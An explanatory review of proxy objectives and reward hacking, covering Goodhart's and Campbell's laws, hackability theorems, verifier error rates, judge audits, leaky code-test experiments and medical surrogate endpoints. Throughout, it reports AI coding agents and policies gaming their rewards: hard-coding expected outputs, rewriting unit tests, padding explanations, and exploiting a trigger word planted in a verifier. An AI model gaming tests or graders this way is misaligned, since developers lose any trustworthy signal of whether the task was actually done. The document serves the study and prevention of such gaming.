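# Making proxy objectives more robust to measurement error and gaming: methods and their limits

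## What a proxy objective is and how it fails

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal, called the target, that nobody can measure or reward directly. Schools, hospitals and government departments have long used proxies, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have little choice but to use them, since a training algorithm needs a number to increase. A proxy can fail through gaming, which AI researchers call reward hacking. This happens when the people or program being assessed find a way to raise the proxy that does nothing for the target or harms it.

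One example is the training of a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands. Its developers want working software but cannot inspect every program it writes, so they reward it when its programs pass unit tests, which are short scripts that call a program with fixed inputs and compare its output with the expected one. The agent can earn the reward by writing a correct program, but also by writing one that stores the expected outputs and returns them, or by editing the tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists test rewriting among the typical exploits of such agents.

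A school judged by exam scores is in a similar position. It can raise its scores by teaching better, drilling pupils on likely questions, or finding reasons to keep weak pupils from taking the exam.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Around 1970 the Bank of England asked its economist Charles Goodhart to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. His estimates pointed to a stable relationship, and the Bank used them as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending, since interest rates would provide enough control if demand for money responded to them reliably. The Bank removed the limits in 1971, but by 1973 the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure it preferred. In his memoir *Whither Now?* Goodhart blames much of this on the rule change, which made banks compete so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money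 and depositing it. He also noticed that in most developed countries, the relationship that failed worst was the one for whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, saying that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it as a means of control. In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

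The psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view by studying social programmes. He set it out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented in 1974. His law is that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to gains in pupils' test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. Police departments under pressure over the share of crimes they solved damaged the justice system as well as the statistic, because they treated burglars more leniently for confessing to old burglaries, including some the burglars had probably not committed.

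Campbell, who admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, wrote that achievement tests may be good indicators of achievement under ordinary teaching but lose that value once scores become the goal of the teaching. How well a proxy worked before anyone relied on it is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work afterwards.

### Target plus error

For any one program or pupil, the score splits into two parts:

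P = T + E

P is the proxy, T is the target on the same scale, and E is the error, P minus T. Wang and colleagues define the error with the opposite sign, as T minus P. A designer can't observe T and E separately in ordinary use, and so has to reason about where the error comes from.

Some measurement error is random, meaning it does not depend on anything the scored party can control. For example, a pupil sleeps badly before the exam, or a unit test fails because a server responded late. Systematic error recurs with some property of the work, such as its length or format. If an exam sets its mathematics questions in long paragraphs, slow readers lose marks every year, regardless of their mathematical ability.

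A systematic error is exploitable when it favours the party being scored and that party can learn to trigger it. Exam questions reused from past papers are one example. Another is a test suite that tries only three inputs, because an agent that has seen them can write the answers into its program. Whether an error is exploitable depends on the party as well as the proxy, since a model that makes a million attempts may easily find a quirk that no pupil would notice.

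Random error cancels when averaged over all schools, but not among the top scorers, because the school with the highest score is likely to have had both high quality and good luck. Suppose that the true quality of schools has a standard deviation of 4 points, that independent exam error has a standard deviation of 3 points, and that both are normally distributed. Scores then have a standard deviation of 5 points, since 4² + 3² = 5². An authority that picks the top scorer out of 100 schools can expect a score about 12.5 points above average, of which on average 8 points are quality and 4.5 are luck. The top scorer out of 10 schools would be about 7.7 points above average, of which 2.8 are luck. Picking from more schools therefore raises both the expected quality and the expected luck of the winner, even if no school cheats.

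The effect can be much worse with pass-or-fail tests, which can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If 300 of 1,000 programs are correct, 370 pass, and 19% of those are wrong. On a harder task, where only 20 of the 1,000 are correct, 118 pass, and 83% of those are wrong. The tests are just as accurate on the harder task, but a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong because fewer correct programs were there to begin with.

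El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that how bad this can get depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak law, under which optimising the proxy further does not help the target, from a strong one, under which it harms the target. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. In the schools example, the error has thin tails, and the winner is still a better school than most.

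### How AI training applies the pressure

The closest AI counterpart to picking the top school is best-of-n, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning trains it. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each answer or action. The policy produces answers, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Optimisation pressure is how strongly either method selects for a high proxy score, and it increases with a larger n or longer training.

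Exploitable error is dangerous here because repeated training can amplify it. For example, a coding agent might pass the tests honestly in one attempt out of five and, once in a thousand attempts, try a shortcut that always passes. The developers keep the passing attempts, retrain the agent to imitate them, and repeat. If the honest success rate stays the same, each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by five, so after five rounds the agent takes it about three times out of four. The agent has no such shortcut to learn when the error comes from a late server.

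The score commonly comes from a reward model, a judge or a verifier. A reward model is a second model that learns to score answers numerically from comparisons, usually pairs in which people have marked the better answer. In the standard version, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, so a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. A judge is a language model that grades answers, following written instructions or its own training. As Wang and colleagues point out, a judge passes on its own blind spots, so the policy is trained toward one model's approximation of what people want. A verifier is any automatic check that produces a reward, such as a set of unit tests or a program that compares a final answer with the known one. A judge given a reference answer also counts. Verifiers seem objective but check little of an answer.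 For example, one that reads only the last line of a proof gives a lucky guess the same reward as a valid derivation.

Developers usually keep a copy of the policy from before optimisation, called the reference policy. During training, they subtract from the proxy score a penalty that grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from the reference policy's. This discourages the new policy from moving far from the ordinary answers the reference policy produced, for which there is some reason to expect the proxy to be accurate.

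### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimisation breaks the link between proxy and goal. Its names for them are still used, and the distinction is useful because the four need different fixes.

The schools calculation is an example of *regressional* failure. In another example, from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team chosen by height alone will play worse than its height suggests, because height predicts skill imperfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure has this problem, while *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest of the four types of failure to overcome. These claims are compatible because a designer who knows the size of the noise can discount high scores and stop expecting too much, but discounting adds no information about who can play. Correcting for random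 error and combining several measures are the steps that address regressional failure.

*Extremal* failure occurs when selecting for high proxy scores leads to cases where the proxy's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Height can help an athlete, for example, but the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. The designer may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, such as a straight line to a relationship that curves further out. Conditions may also change past a threshold, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design limit. A reward model trained on ordinary answers can fail in either way on strange ones. Weak optimisation doesn't reach the cases where the proxy fails, so early results give little warning. The remedies are to limit how hard training optimises the proxy and to make learned graders harder to exploit.

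In *causal* failure, the proxy correlates with the target in past data, but changing the proxy does not change the target. Carrying an umbrella, for example, correlates with rain but does not cause it. In a school, a teacher may train pupils in general test-taking technique. Their scores rise, but scores on two different tests now agree less well, because differences in technique used to account for part of the agreement. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the pupils need not be worse off. A teacher who alters the grades removes the connection between grades and learning altogether. The best time to catch causal failure is before relying on the proxy, by deliberately changing it and checking whether the target changes too.

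*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own aims. The usual example, which may be legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Methods that address this kind of failure include making automatic tests harder to cheat, giving less weight to measures that people can manipulate, using audits and secrecy, and monitoring the proxy while it is in use.

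The categories overlap in practice. A teacher who changes grades is a causal case if the teacher chose the measure and an adversarial one if someone else did. A coding agent that rewrites its tests looks adversarial, though it may have no hostile intent. *Embedded Agency* points out that a search through a large enough space of strategies is bound to include some that work against the proxy. It also proposes a rough order in which the failures appear as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. That order is based on argument rather than measurement. If it is roughly right, using a proxy under weak optimisation tests it only against the earlier failures.

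### Why no proxy is safe for every policy

Could a designer find a proxy that is simpler than the target and still impossible to game? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this question an exact form. Write J_P(π) for the total proxy reward that a policy π can expect, and J_T(π) for the total target reward. Proxy and target are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

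J_P(π′) > J_P(π) and J_T(π′) < J_T(π).

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the proxy score but worsens the result on the target. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy and target are unhackable. A trivial reward, which is the same for every policy, is also unhackable but gives no guidance.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only a clean attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner prefers the two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, has an expected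 proxy reward of 0.1, and a policy that always cleans only the kitchen has 0, but the owner values them at 0.1 and 1 respectively.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable with respect to a non-trivial target only if it ranks every policy exactly as the target does. To calculate a policy's expected reward, multiply how often the policy takes each action in each situation by the reward for doing so, then add the results. Each reward function therefore has one uphill direction in the space of those frequencies. If two reward functions have different uphill directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and a policy that can shift its probabilities slightly has room to take that step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recovers the theorem from a more general argument about uphill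 directions.

The theorem still applies under milder restrictions, such as considering only policies that are close to the best by the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness, since both sets leave room for small steps in every direction. For a finite list of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the target always exists, provided that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this condition to the original proof. The finite result is little help with a language model, because training moves the model's probabilities in small steps rather than choosing from a short list. The theorem may not fully apply to language models either, because a network has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent may not fill the space as the theorem requires.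 Skalse and colleagues only partly characterise infinite sets of that sort, so this gap is a weak basis for a guarantee.

So the theorem rules out a proxy that is safe to optimise when the policies are unrestricted. It does not show that optimising an imperfect proxy will go wrong, because a proxy counts as hackable if it and the target rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, including policies that training would never visit. The definition also counts harmless disagreements, where some elaborate behaviour would serve the target very well but score badly on the proxy. In the paper's example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The paper acknowledges that the definition is arguably too strict and suggests looser versions, such as ignoring reversals that reduce the target by less than a small amount.

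The later paper *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability, under its own assumptions, for only two policies, the reference policy and the best policy under its learned reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) don't require the proxy's rankings to match the target's. They count a measure as a proxy if it correlates with the target over the situations and actions that some base policy produces, and they define hacking as ending up with less of the target than the base policy achieved. For example, average traffic speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives roughly as people normally do.

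That standard is much easier to meet, but it gives less protection. In four realistic simulations, ranging from traffic control to training a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the proxy correlated with the target under the base policy, but that the correlation broke down when they optimised the proxy without constraining the policy. The optimised policy then did worse on the target than the base policy had. A proxy can therefore be good enough over a limited range of behaviour, but the designer has to find out how far that range extends and keep the optimisation inside it.

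## Testing a proxy before relying on it

Before developers train a coding agent against a test suite, they can find out how often the suite passes incorrect programs, how often it fails correct ones, and whether an agent could learn to exploit these errors. This requires some expensive human work, but only on a sample of programs.

### A validation procedure

The developers first write down the target, precisely enough that two people would grade the same program alike. Error rates mean little without this. Gupta and Joshi point out in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic verifiers, that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a success if the target is correct answers and a false positive if the target is valid reasoning. Agreeing on a target can take effort. For *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a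 study of video games and simulated robots, Shihab, Akter and Sharma asked five researchers and practitioners to propose a true objective for each of 15 environments. The five then rated the proposals over three rounds until at least 80% of them agreed.

The next step is to collect trusted checks, which are measurements that take more effort but are closer to the target, such as an expert's reading of a program. These checks have errors too, but they must at least be independent of the proxy. Shihab and colleagues had three experts label 2,156 training episodes by hand, and labelled another 13,091 by a vote among their automatic detectors. They report the detectors' accuracy only on the hand-labelled set, since scoring the detectors against their own votes would be circular.

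The sample should include answers that the proxy rejected as well as those it accepted, because reading only accepted answers can't reveal correct ones that were rejected. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 answers that a mathematics checker had rejected were correct, often because the checker mishandled formatting or notation.

From the sample, the developers estimate the rate of false positives among wrong answers and the rate of false negatives among right ones. They need both because verifiers differ in the direction of their mistakes. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Small samples can badly mislead here. If a test suite rejects all of 300 wrong programs, its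 false positive rate is probably below 1%, but if it rejects all of four, the rate could still be as high as 53%. (Both are 95% upper limits.)

A proxy can also be tested by having someone try to earn the reward without doing the task. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that this matters most for agents, since an agent that can run code has many unintended ways to complete a task. What the test finds depends on how hard the tester tries. In a sample of real software-repair tasks, an automated attacker got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 18.4% of tasks when it had one attempt at each, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. Finding no loopholes is therefore reassuring only about attackers who try no harder than the tester did.

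Finally, the developers repeat the trusted checks on answers that already have high proxy scores. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a flourish that gets the top score from a judge whether or not the answer is right. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about two such answers, which a reviewer could easily dismiss as bad luck. If the developers use best-of-100 sampling, they will keep an answer with the flourish 63% of the time, assuming nothing else scores as high.

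### Why error rates need a base rate

The test suite described earlier let through mostly wrong programs on the harder task because of a low base rate, which is the share of all answers that are right. If b is the base rate, and FP and FN are the two error rates, the share of accepted answers that are right is

b(1 − FN) / [b(1 − FN) + (1 − b)FP].

If a verifier with a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate checks 1,000 answers, half of them right, it accepts 400 of the 500 right answers and 50 of the 500 wrong ones, so 89% of the answers it accepts are right. If only 100 of the 1,000 are right, it accepts 80 of those and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, and the share falls to 47%.

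Reducing false negatives would barely help on the harder set. Even if the verifier accepted every right answer, only 53% of the answers it accepted would be right. To get back to 89%, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 10% to about 1.1%. So they should take their trusted sample from tasks as hard as the ones they will train on, and check most carefully for false positives on tasks where the model rarely succeeds.

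### Overall correlation and ranking within a prompt

Developers often evaluate a judge that gives graded scores by correlating its scores with trusted ones across a whole benchmark. But a high correlation may show only that the judge can tell easy prompts from hard ones. Suppose two answers to an easy question deserve 8 and 10, and two answers to a hard question deserve 2 and 4. A judge that gives both easy answers 9 and both hard answers 3 has a correlation of 0.95 with the deserved scores, but is no help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

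*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in practice. The study used GPT-5 to score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data. The overall correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but it fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so most of the agreement had little to do with which answer to a given prompt was better.

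A more useful measure is what Landesberg calls recovery:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick),

where each term is the average reference score of the answers chosen in that way. Suppose that four candidates have scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74, so a judge with 100% recovery gets 0.90 and one with 0% gets 0.74. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It picked the best of the four candidates 31.6% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for a blind guess.

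Much of the loss came from ties. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of the pairs it scored were tied. When Landesberg instead showed it two answers together and asked which was better, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61% on the same 7,000 pairs. These included 500 easy pairs with one deliberately bad answer, which raised the recovery figures, and the gains did not always hold up in stricter tests with four candidates. Landesberg also assumed the reference scores were correct, so errors in them may explain some of the disagreement.

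A judge's ability to rank answers to the same prompt should matter for training too, though Landesberg did not test this. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, draws several answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how its score compares with the group's average. Subtracting the average removes any part of the judge's scores that reflects only how hard the prompt is.

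### Stress tests and probe audits

An evaluator stress test checks for systematic error by editing answers and comparing their scores. The tester writes two groups of variants of an answer. The first changes only the format, such as by adding headings or a confident opening sentence, and the second changes only the content, such as by altering a number or reversing the conclusion. After checking that the first group keeps the original meaning and the second doesn't, the tester compares how much the scores change in each group. If reformatting moves an evaluator's score by 1.2 points on average and false content moves it by 0.4, the evaluator is three times as sensitive to format as to content, and a policy could gain more by adding headings than by getting the facts right.

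The test covers only edits that somebody thought of. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language-model judges approved a response consisting of a single colon, and few testers would have thought to include that among their formatting changes. The test is worth repeating on a trained policy's answers. In another study from the survey, researchers trained a policy against a model that graded its reasoning steps. When they rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

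A probe audit also uses prepared answers, but to predict what training will do. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried this in a setting where they could calculate the target exactly. They wrote rules that allow or block an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool it wants to use and the user's role. A language model then had to explain each decision by citing the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out which features mattered in each one. The target is, roughly, a score between 0 and 1 for citing those features and no others.

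The researchers then made several flawed versions of this exact verifier. One checks only that the explanation names the right decision. Another checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to determine the decision, so an explanation that cites every feature gets a full score. A third checks how many of the relevant features are cited, without penalizing irrelevant ones. Others randomly misread which features the explanation cites.

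Before any training, they ran each verifier on prepared explanations of 60 cases, some faithful, some padded and some wrong. They measured its selection error, the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. They also recorded whether it scored too generously or too harshly on average. Then they trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The model's true score at the start was 0.73.

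| Verifier used for training | Selection error before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84 and 0.91 (two runs) |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Ignores padding | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.14 | 0.68 and 0.65 (two runs) |
| Checks sufficiency only | 0.21 | 0.67 and 0.64 (two runs) |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Checks the decision only | 0.50 | 0.71 |

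The sufficiency check is the clearest case of gaming. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in the first run the verifier scored them at 0.94 when their true score was 0.67. The decision-only check had the worst selection error but did less damage. Nearly every explanation named the right decision and so earned the same reward, which left the algorithm with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. For this reason the researchers add a short pilot run to the audit, and estimate

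damage ≈ β × s × u,

where damage is the loss of true score compared with exact training, s is the selection error measured on the training cases, and u is the share of steps in which the answers receive different scores. In their first set of runs β was 1.81 for generous verifiers and 0.77 for harsh ones. A generous verifier is worse because it pays for bad behaviour that the model can learn, whereas a harsh one mostly wastes good behaviour.

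They fitted this formula after seeing those results, and its numbers did not carry over to a second software implementation, where the two values of β were 0.57 and 0.18. Generous verifiers still did more damage per unit of selection error, and the sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, though clearly in only seven. The audit therefore seems useful for choosing between verifiers, at least for small models on this kind of task, but not for predicting how much harm a verifier will do.

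The audit corrected one false alarm. A language-model judge scored the untrained model's explanations at 0.88 when their true score was 0.73, which led the researchers to expect the model to game the judge during training. The audit found a selection error of only 0.09 and showed that the judge scored slightly harshly on average. In a single run, the model trained against this judge finished at 0.87, level with exact training.

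### An experiment with leaky code tests

Outside such a laboratory, a developer has to work with verifiers whose faults nobody planted. A test suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time, so the error does not average out during training as random errors, such as those from server delays, would. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how such repeated errors affect a model, and set the main comparison and the tolerable amount of harm before collecting the data.

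In both arms of the experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public collection. In the leaky arm, a program earned the reward by passing MBPP's own tests, about three per task. In the hardened arm, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang ran GRPO for 400 steps in both arms, with the same settings and the same five random seeds. Zhang later repeated the experiment with models from two other families, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

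Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and ran the original tests and the extra ones on them. A task's leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. For example, if ten of the 16 pass the original tests and four of those ten fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 40%. This static audit needs one round of sampling and no training.

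The audit predicted well where the reward would go wrong. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness and the share of its rewarded programs that later failed the extra tests was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both measures put the tasks in the same order. The correlation was 0.79 after Zhang adjusted for task difficulty, and 0.81 and 0.70 in the other two families. On tasks the audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

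The leaky arm earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the hardened arm. Zhang then gave both trained models 292 tasks that they had not trained on and scored them with the extra tests. The hardened arm finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points behind to 0.74 ahead. Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest tolerable harm, and the upper bound on the leaky arm's loss was 0.75. Both arms had improved on the untrained model, so the small gap does not mean that training had failed in both. The other model families also stayed within the margin overall, although the Llama results on the MBPP tasks alone were too imprecise to show whether the loss there was within it.

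So the higher reward was almost all inflation, but it did little measurable harm. Zhang's explanation is that the false positives were ordinary mistakes the models already made before training. Correct and incorrect programs that pass earn the same reward, so the reward does not push the model from correct programs toward incorrect ones. The false positive share of rewarded programs rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, and a search found no sign of tricks that looked deliberate.

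The extra tests were also imperfect. Zhang went through all 2,821 false positives in the first family and confirmed that 48% were wrong programs. Many of the others had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. With earlier versions of the sorting rules, the figure was 69% and then 60%.

With five seeds per arm, the experiment could not reliably detect a loss of 0.2 to 1.5 points. Zhang also ran two of the families for 800 steps and found no growth in false positives, but the Llama runs would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. The results do not cover larger models, longer tasks or tests that an agent can edit, and a stronger model may find shortcuts that the tested models could not.

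Other false positives can do far more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted a fault in an arithmetic verifier, so that any answer containing the word "python" earned the reward. Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. When the fault gave the reward only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Unlike in Zhang's tests, one simple trick worked on every question, which a false positive rate alone would not show. A developer who finds false positives should check whether they share a feature that a model could produce at will.

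### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Zhang could tell inflation from skill only by comparing two arms on a measure close to the target. Medical researchers learned to insist on such comparisons after relying on proxies that failed. Their proxies, called surrogate endpoints, are measurements such as cholesterol that stand in for outcomes such as survival, because counting deaths takes years and many patients. A surrogate that predicts deaths well among untreated patients can still be a poor guide to a drug, because the drug's effect on the surrogate may not predict its effect on deaths.

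In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for deciding when a surrogate is good enough. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must be associated with the outcome. The demanding criterion is that the surrogate captures the whole of the treatment's effect. If Z is the treatment, P the surrogate and T the outcome, this means that

Pr(T | P, Z) = Pr(T | P).

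Once a doctor knows a patient's cholesterol, learning whether the patient took the drug should add nothing to the prediction of death.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, showed how badly a plausible surrogate could fail. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The investigators first gave the drugs to heart attack survivors and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. Two of the drugs were encainide and flecainide, which 755 patients received, while 743 received a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo. Deaths from abnormal heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, accounted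 for 43 of the 63 and 16 of the 26.

Every patient in the comparison had responded well according to the surrogate, so a poor response to the drug does not explain the surrogate's failure. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen when the treatment has a second effect that the surrogate does not capture. A drug might prevent two deaths per 100 patients by suppressing extra heartbeats but cause five by disturbing the heart's rhythm in another way, for a net increase of three. The paradox can also occur when the surrogate and the outcome share a cause that the drug does not affect, or when the patients whose surrogate improves are not the ones who would benefit.

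Prentice's main criterion is hard to confirm, because it requires a trial that measures both the surrogate and the outcome, and a small trial may miss an effect on the outcome that the surrogate doesn't account for. Researchers now more often pool many randomised trials and check whether larger effects on the surrogate went with larger effects on the outcome. This is better evidence than a correlation among patients, though a drug that works in a new way can still fail to follow the pattern.

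For a test suite, the equivalent criterion is that the share of passing programs that work should be the same before and after training against the tests. This roughly held in Zhang's first family, where false positives remained at about 15% of rewarded programs. Where it does not hold, testing the proxy on the original model's programs gives little information about its accuracy on the trained model's programs.

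### Error rates change during training

Most published verifiers' error rates are measured on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers that the verifier has to grade. In one study in the Gupta and Joshi survey, a verifier working without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one.

Measuring the share of accepted answers that are right could hide this. If the verifier also rejected 20% of right answers, and the stronger model got 80% of its answers right, then 79% of accepted answers would be right. That share seems high, but it would come entirely from the model's own accuracy. The verifier would accept 83% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones, so its approval would not be evidence that an answer is right.

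That study compared different models rather than following one through training. Gupta and Joshi say it is still a hypothesis that verifiers with reference answers deteriorate in the same way, and the false positives in Zhang's experiment did not grow. There is some direct evidence of deterioration in judges. When researchers trained a policy on medical questions with a weak judge grading against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not actually met grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

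Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the verifier's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and recording a trusted score alongside the reward throughout. Developers have reason to compare the score with the reward during training, because if they wait until the end, they may find that the policy spent most of its training learning from a verifier that no longer worked.

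## Correcting for random measurement error

Once developers know how noisy a proxy is, they can correct for some of the noise without building a better proxy. The corrections are ordinary statistical methods for random error, and they can fail badly when a policy can learn to trigger the error.

### Shrinking scores towards the average

A very high score is usually partly due to luck, so the best estimate of the target is less extreme than the score. The size of the correction depends on the proxy's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in the target.

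Take P = T + E as before, with an error that averages zero and is unrelated to the target. The best straight-line prediction of T from P has the slope Cov(T, P) / Var(P). Because the error is unrelated to T, the top of that fraction is Var(T) and the bottom is Var(T) + Var(E), so the slope is the reliability. The line passes through the average, which gives

estimated target = prior mean + reliability × (score − prior mean).

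The prior mean is the quality one would expect of an option before seeing its score, usually the average of similar options. Statisticians call adjusting a score toward this mean shrinkage. In the schools example the reliability was 16/25, or 0.64, so a winning score 12.5 points above average indicated quality only 8 points above average.

Suppose a developer has 100 options whose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and measures each one once with a noise variance of 1. The highest score will be about 3.55 on average. The reliability is 0.5, so the top-scoring option will have a true value of about 1.77. If the developer measures each option four times and averages the results, the noise variance falls to 0.25 and the reliability rises to 0.8. The highest score falls to about 2.80, but the top option's true value rises to about 2.24. Anyone who compared the two procedures by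 their highest scores would therefore choose the worse one. Using the same 400 measurements to test 400 options once each would yield a top option with a true value of about 2.10, so here repeating measurements is better than testing more options. The figures for repeated measurement assume that the four errors are independent, which is often untrue when the measures are related.

If every score is equally noisy, shrinkage lowers the developer's expectations but doesn't change the ranking. If some scores are noisier than others, it can reverse the ranking. With the same prior, a score of 3 with a noise variance of 3 has a reliability of 0.25 and shrinks to 0.75. A score of 1.5 with a noise variance of 0.25 has a reliability of 0.8 and shrinks to 1.2. A leaderboard sorted by raw score would put the first option on top, even though its expected true value is lower.

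Smith and Winkler (2006) named the underlying problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on business decisions. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one will be too high on average. If three projects are all worth nothing and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimates before choosing. A manager who only wants to know what the chosen project is worth can also measure it again, since the new measurement played no part in the choice.

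Shrinkage requires an estimate of the reliability. One way to estimate it is to score the same items twice and correlate the two sets of scores. The correlation equals the reliability if the errors are independent, but they may not be if the same judge scores the same answers twice. If the judge always overrates long answers, that bias will appear in both sets of scores and raise the correlation as if it were a real difference in quality. The straight-line formula can also mislead when very large errors are common.

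### Choosing a short-term metric from past experiments

A company that runs many randomised experiments on its website may care whether users are still active in a year, but has to decide within weeks whether to keep a change. It needs a short-term metric, and its past experiments are the best evidence for which one to use. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) judges a metric by the correlation between its measured effect in a short experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome. If the measurement noise is independent of the true effects, this works out as

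quality = correlation between the true effects × √reliability.

Suppose metric A's true effects have a correlation of 0.9 with true effects on the long-term outcome, but its reliability is only 0.25. Metric B has a correlation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.81. A metric's quality is its correlation times the square root of its reliability, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for A and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for B, so B is the better choice. With nine times as many users, the noise variance falls to a ninth, and A's quality rises to 0.78 while B's rises only to 0.59. The paper's main practical lesson is that the best metric depends on the size of the experiment.

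The company cannot calculate the first correlation directly from past experiments, because it measured both effects on the same users. If one arm happened to get keener users, both metrics will be higher in that arm even if the change had no effect. Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate how much of the correlation these chance differences produce, subtract it, and find the best weighted combination of metrics. On a large collection of experiments from a commercial recommendation system, their combinations compared well with several simpler choices. The method assumes that a new experiment resembles the old ones, so it offers little protection when a team tries an entirely new kind of change.

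Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) use individual records rather than a collection of experiments. Their *surrogate index* predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term ones, and is fitted on data that contain both. Analysts then compute the prediction for everyone in a new experiment and compare the two arms' averages.

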